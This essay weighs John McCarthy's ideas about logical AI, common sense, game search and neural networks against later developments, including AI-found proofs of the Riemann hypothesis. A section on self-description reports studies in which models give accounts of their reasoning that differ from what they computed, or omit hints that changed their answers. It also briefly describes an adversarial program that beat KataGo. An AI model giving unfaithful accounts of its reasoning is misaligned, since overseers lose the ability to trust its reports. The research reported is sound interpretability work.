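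An approximate object has no exact definition. Mount Everest, for example, has no exact boundary, and two geographers working separately would disagree about which rocks belong to it. Yet Hillary and Tenzing definitely climbed it in 1953. There is also a definite answer to whether Mallory and Irvine reached the top in 1924, though nobody knows it. A chicken's welfare is also an approximate concept. Feeding the bird helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but there may be no fact about whether it would be better off pampered and eventually slaughtered or living free and exposed to foxes. McCarthy thought it a waste of time to define such things precisely. He wanted machines to draw firm conclusions from vague concepts, and in *Concepts of Logical AI* he left open whether that would require changing logic itself.

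All this serves what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, the ability of a system to take in a new fact about a problem without a person having to redesign it. His test case was again the missionaries and cannibals. AI textbooks usually describe each state of the puzzle by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000, and a student can write a program that finds the eleven crossings. If the puzzle also says that there is one oar on each bank, and that one person can row with a single oar but two people need both, a person sees at once that a cannibal can paddle over, fetch the second oar and come back, which leaves the original puzzle. The three numbers can't represent where the oars are, so a programmer must start again, a kind of repair McCarthy called "education by brain surgery".

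McCarthy listed about twenty of these additions, including a bridge, a leaking boat and a missionary who can walk on water, and he knew of no formal description that could accommodate all or even most of them. He warned that researchers using other methods would face the same problem and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". He also got one of the additions wrong. He wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each cannot, and Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can.

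### Defaults learned from text

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, learns that birds fly and penguins don't from its training text, not from axioms that someone wrote. It can also learn conventions about what people can leave unsaid. In McCarthy's example of these conventions, he hires you to build a bird cage. If you leave off the top, he doesn't have to pay you, even though he never said his bird could fly. But if you include a top and he complains that you wasted money because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, since McCarthy should have told you.

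McCarthy doubted that probabilities could do this job, because they normally require a list of all the possibilities in advance, and nobody considering the river puzzle would list winged horses. This objection has less force against language models, which assign probabilities to words, because any proposal, however odd, can be put into words. McCarthy observed that English combined with human background knowledge has good elaboration tolerance, but he didn't expect that a machine could acquire that knowledge by adjusting numbers. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, he wrote that to learn many important concepts a machine "must have more than a set of weights".

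Logicians devised one of the early tests of common sense. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the machine must identify what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 percent of them right, and the test was no longer useful as a measure of common sense.

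In 2024, Alina Leidinger and colleagues ran a test closer to McCarthy's bird example. They gave seven language models general statements such as "Birds fly" along with exceptions such as "Penguins don't fly". The models mostly handled the exceptions as people do. But their answers about the general statement also changed when they were given the fact that owls fly, which supports it, or that lions have manes, which is irrelevant. An irrelevant fact could not change the conclusion of a logical system with axioms like McCarthy's. These models are now old, so the result is useful mainly for showing what kind of error to look for.

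In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on a close relative of the missionaries puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves of one Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost without error, but it failed at a river crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. Alex Lawsen soon pointed out that some of the larger crossings, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, have no solution, so the models should not have lost marks for failing to solve them. McCarthy had also made a mistake about a boat for three. Careful people lose track of what follows when they alter a puzzle, so keeping track of it is a hard standard to apply to machines.

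The best recent evidence on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, for which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and the team ran each model repeatedly to see whether it would be right every time.

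The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some weaker models did far worse, and for one of the 18 the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding always was 80 percentage points.

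Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only about 89 percent of the time. The exam is also tilted against the models, since Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. It contains little of the common-sense reasoning that interested McCarthy, with only 16 prompts on common sense and physical reasoning and 8 on cause and effect.

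Most of the remaining failures involve vision. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses. McCarthy would have treated vision as part of the common sense problem. He held that an intelligent system must work out the reality behind appearances, such as solid objects from flat images. He also thought babies might be born with a grasp of flexible three-dimensional objects, which programs lacked.

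In ordinary conversation, language models have largely solved McCarthy's three problems by another route. They distinguish the two Holmeses, discuss Everest without a list of its rocks, and accept an extra oar when a sentence of plain English adds one. McCarthy allowed for something like this in 2004, when he wrote that if logic succeeded, people would understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals, whereas a learning system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding".

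This lack of understanding makes a language model's mistakes harder to correct. If a circumscribed theory gives a wrong answer about penguins, a person can find the axiom responsible and correct it for every penguin at once. A person can also correct a language model's bad assumption within a conversation, such as GPT-6 Astra's treatment of missing answers as a finding in the Epoch pilot, but can't be sure that the model won't make the same mistake next week. One would expect a system whose defaults nobody can inspect to be unreliable in this way, averaging 86 percent on questions that most people find easy.

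But explicit axioms didn't guarantee sensible conclusions either. Hanks and McDermott wrote four short axioms that seemed obvious, yet they still allowed a gun to become unloaded on its own. A database with millions of axioms would probably allow many such unintended conclusions. With logic, though, Hanks and McDermott could prove exactly which sequences of events their axioms allowed and see why the unwanted one was included. Language models get the gun example right, but nobody can yet analyze them in this way.

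## Search, proof and learning

McCarthy also judged particular methods in the 2006 slides, writing, "The ideas that work for chess are inadequate for go." One of the chess ideas was his own. At Dartmouth in 1956, Alex Bernstein of IBM presented a chess program he was still building. McCarthy recalled inventing alpha-beta pruning in response, a way of skipping moves that can't affect the choice, but said Bernstein was unconvinced.

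### From chess to go

Suppose a program is choosing between two moves and scores positions by how good they are for its own side. The opponent has two replies to the first move, worth 3 and 5, and will choose the 3, so the first move is worth 3. The program then finds that one reply to the second move is worth 2. The second move can't be worth more than that, so the program rejects it without looking at the other replies, of which there may be thirty.

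If each position allows b moves, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining b⁴ positions. With alpha-beta pruning, a program that tries the best moves first gets the same answer by examining only 2b² − 1.

| Game | Moves per position | Positions four moves ahead | Best case with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| Go | about 250 | 3,906,250,000 | 124,999 |

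In the best case, a chess program can look six moves ahead by examining 85,749 positions, fewer than a go program needs to look four moves ahead.

The program also has to score the positions where it stops searching. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a more elaborate score of this kind with a search of about 200 million positions a second. Nobody managed to write a good scoring rule for go, where the stones are all alike and a group's survival may depend on a fight forty moves later.

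In his March 2004 slides, McCarthy gave a different explanation for why go programs were far weaker than chess programs. A person looking at a go board divides it into local fights, works on each separately and then considers how they interact. He wrote that research on this kind of reasoning had hardly started.

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It used two kinds of neural network. One learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It proposed promising moves, so the search tried fewer moves at each position. The other learned from games AlphaGo had played against itself. It estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the search didn't need to run to the end of the game. AlphaGo followed promising lines, scored the positions it reached, and passed each score back to the moves that had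 led there. After many thousands of trials, it played the move it had tried most often.

McCarthy was right about go. Programs that combined search with handwritten scoring never reached professional strength, and it took learned evaluation to get there. Search still mattered. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, was far stronger than the version that beat Lee, but with its search turned off it was slightly weaker than the version that beat Fan Hui, a much lower-ranked professional, in 2015. The new ideas also worked for chess. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, beat the best conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

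His diagnosis held up less well, since nobody programmed AlphaGo to divide the board into local fights. But he may have been partly right. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a go program that is normally much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A person who sees the ring as one object can tell that it is close to being captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program.

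McCarthy also wanted programs that search no more than people do, and AlphaGo searched far more than that. He said in October 2006 that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs", which is also true of AlphaGo.

### The direction of an "if"

McCarthy complained that resolution, the standard method of automatic proof since 1965, discards information. Resolution first rewrites every statement as a list of alternatives joined by "or", so "if A then B" becomes "not A or B". To prove B from A and "not A or B", the program assumes "not B" and looks for a contradiction. "Not B" and "not A or B" give "not A", which contradicts A, so B must be true.

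Rewriting a statement as a list of alternatives preserves its truth but loses the advice in it. A person reads "if I drive to the airport, I will be at the airport" as a suggestion for getting there. "If I am not at the airport, I have not driven there" is equally true but useless to a traveller, yet both sentences become the same list. A program with thousands of such lists has little indication of which to combine, and may produce many correct but pointless conclusions.

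Uniform methods can still do well in a small, exact subject. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which used a relative of resolution, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. Programmers can also restore direction to the search. In Prolog, a language from the early 1970s, a rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions to establish first, and the order in which the programmer writes them guides the search.

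McCarthy had wanted something more ambitious since he presented *Programs with Common Sense* in 1958. That paper described the "advice taker", a program that a person could explain things to. The paper's main example, getting from a desk at home to the airport by walking to the car and driving, took 17 premises. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence the program had would lie in how it chose its premises, not in the routine that drew conclusions from them. The Logic Theorist and Gelernter's geometry program had their rules of thumb for guiding the search built into the code. The advice taker would hold such rules as sentences in its own language, so that a person could improve them by talking to it.

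McCarthy hoped to formalize the rules of thumb in another paper before starting to program. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in the audience, said McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out, for instance, that its rule for "at" could make everything near everything else. In October 2006 McCarthy still wanted systems that reason about their own reasoning methods, but admitted, "I still have not been able to make specific proposals."

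### The proofs of 2026

The AI proofs of 2026 divide the work much as the 1958 paper proposed. A language model chooses what to try. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, tests every step but doesn't assess whether it is interesting. OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

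The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function (points where the function equals zero) lie on one vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

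The proof was too long for anyone to read in a day, but computers could check it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, to make sure the proof was of the right statement. They also ran several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he had found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

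*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He had asked Claude to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His example comes from Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which depends on making a function vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating one extra degree of vanishing. For a sum over the primes of length X, it suggested a chain of length √X. This was the kind of strategic choice McCarthy thought a prover should be able to make, although a human had picked the direction.

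An earlier result shows more about how such choices are made. That summer Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going. It then directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are on the line, up from the 41.6 percent mathematicians had previously proved. Only two of the copies developed the key ideas, and thirty tried to find new ones and failed.

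Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one of the two, which was told to put a limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of a certain matrix. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise what a matrix does.) After fifty minutes it wrote that this count was zero wherever anyone could compute it, so there was "nothing to fit". Later that night it counted the positive eigenvalues instead.

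Part of that argument is simple. If a list of numbers has a positive sum S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of the numbers must be positive. For example, if ten numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are positive. The copy could work out both sums for the eigenvalues from the primes, without knowing where the zeros are, and the result pointed to a positive share of about three quarters. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can account for at most one positive eigenvalue. Each zero on the line can also account for at most one. So if 100 zeros produce at least 75 positive eigenvalues, at most 25 pairs are off the line, and at least 50 zeros are on it.

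The copy then listed ways the result might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The Claude that had assigned the task also thought the result was probably wrong, and sent it to more copies to check.

### Can the machine describe its own method?

In practice, this achieves much of what McCarthy wanted in 1958. Claude wrote down its strategies, criticised them and dropped one that was not working. A person with no special knowledge of the mathematics or the program improved Claude's performance by talking to it, though mostly with messages like "believe in yourself" rather than the more informative advice McCarthy presumably had in mind.

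But in the advice taker, a sentence about method would have been a premise, and anyone could have traced how it led to the next step. A language model's description of its method may not accurately describe what the model is computing. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

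For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions for models that reason in writing before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Later in 2025, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, so models have some access to their own workings, but it is not dependable.

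These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and findings from a short arithmetic question may not apply to a mathematical project that runs for hours. The record of the August result can't resolve this, because it leaves out the model's private reasoning. It contains the notes, scripts and drafts that the copy was instructed to write. Claude also wrote the explanatory comments, working afterwards from the same record.

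None of this matters for establishing that a theorem is true, because Lean checks the proof regardless of how the model says it found it. But it matters to people who want to learn the method. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Provers can now largely be told how to reason, as McCarthy demanded, but their reasoning about methods isn't open to inspection, which he also wanted.

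### What one straight line can't do

McCarthy called it a bad idea to base machine learning on linear discriminations. A linear discrimination sorts cases into two classes by multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, a straight line on a graph separates the two classes.

It can't represent some very simple rules. Suppose two switches control the lamp on a staircase, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule logicians call exclusive-or. Up counts as 1 and down as 0, the weights are v and w, and the threshold is t. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the lamp must be off, so t can't be negative. With one switch up, the lamp must be on, so v and w must each exceed t. Then v + w exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so any weights and threshold that meet these conditions also turn the lamp on when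 both switches are up and it should be off.

A hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. The final output is 1 if A − B is more than 0.5.

| Switches | A | B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
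| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit still performs a linear discrimination, but the network can do more because the units turn their totals into a yes or no before passing them on. If they passed on the plain totals, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

So McCarthy's objection is correct about a single layer but doesn't apply to networks with several. Researchers knew this well before 2006. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how a small change to each weight, in any layer, would affect the error. By the late 1990s, banks were using many-layered networks to read cheques. But much of the machine learning of 2006 still relied on linear discriminations, often after a person had chosen useful inputs. Exclusive-or becomes linear if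 someone supplies the product of the two inputs as a third input. Deep networks learn such features without a person supplying them. The last step in a language model is still linear. It scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have computed.

His deeper objection, from 1958, was about abstraction. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. McCarthy wrote that no existing or proposed scheme could discover anything as abstract as "the opposition", a checkers principle about which player can force the other to give way. He also argued that very few of the possible nerve nets do anything interesting, and that a small, useful change in behaviour doesn't correspond to a simple change in the net. This is a strong argument against finding networks by trial and error, but it largely doesn't apply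 to backpropagation, which gives a direction of improvement for millions of weights at once.

There is also some evidence that networks form abstractions. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found that they could read human chess concepts, such as threats to the king, from the internal activity of AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing itself. They did much of this with weighted sums of that activity.

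### "They aren't there either"

McCarthy didn't rule out neural networks, though he said the people working on them "aren't there either". In the March 2004 slides, he asked whether more of the same (computers a thousand times faster, more axioms for Cyc and bigger neural nets) would produce human-level AI, and answered "No." He also wrote in those slides that approaches imitating biology "should work eventually" if they became more general. In 2005 he allowed that neural nets "may also work" after big changes.

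In July 2006, the month of the Dartmouth anniversary, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train networks with many layers one layer at a time. Osindero spoke about this line of work at the conference where McCarthy gave the opening talk. The technique revived interest in deep networks, though researchers later dropped it.

Whether McCarthy's "No" was right depends on how much of the later progress came from size. The case for size is strong. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge, citing chess and go. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, within reach of several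 companies by 2026, uses roughly a hundred million times as many operations as AlexNet's did. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the related view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness what comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data.

New ideas have let researchers do much more with that computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet took 1/44 as much computation in 2019 as in 2012. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. For later models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. They estimated that algorithms became about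 six times as efficient each year, which would compound to a factor of 216 over three years.

Estimates of this kind vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year, compared with about three in the best-known earlier paper. It includes the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage, and it measures how little computing power developers need to match a level already reached, which may be easier than going beyond it.

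The transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, is probably the most important of the ideas. Earlier language networks mostly read a text one word at a time and kept what they had read in a running summary. A transformer relates each word directly to the others, using learned weights for their relevance, and can process all the words at once during training. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the switch made a huge difference and that the advantage grows with network size.

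Later, developers trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these reasoning models. Progress in initial training has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the models' error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. We can't determine from that rate alone how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

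The clearest recent testimony for the importance of ideas comes from Anthropic, a company that spends enormous sums on computers. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so those 2026 models used at most about five times as much computation and are vastly more capable. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

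The credit may be impossible to divide neatly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements give little or no benefit in small training runs but a large one in big runs. He illustrates this, using invented numbers, with a design that saves 10 percent in a small run and makes a much larger one four times as efficient. On the computers of 2006, a transformer might have looked like a minor variation that nobody had much reason to pursue.

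McCarthy's "No" therefore looks right about the neural nets of 2004, since making them larger would probably not have been enough to produce today's language models. But he was wrong to list faster computers alongside them as a separate, less important matter.
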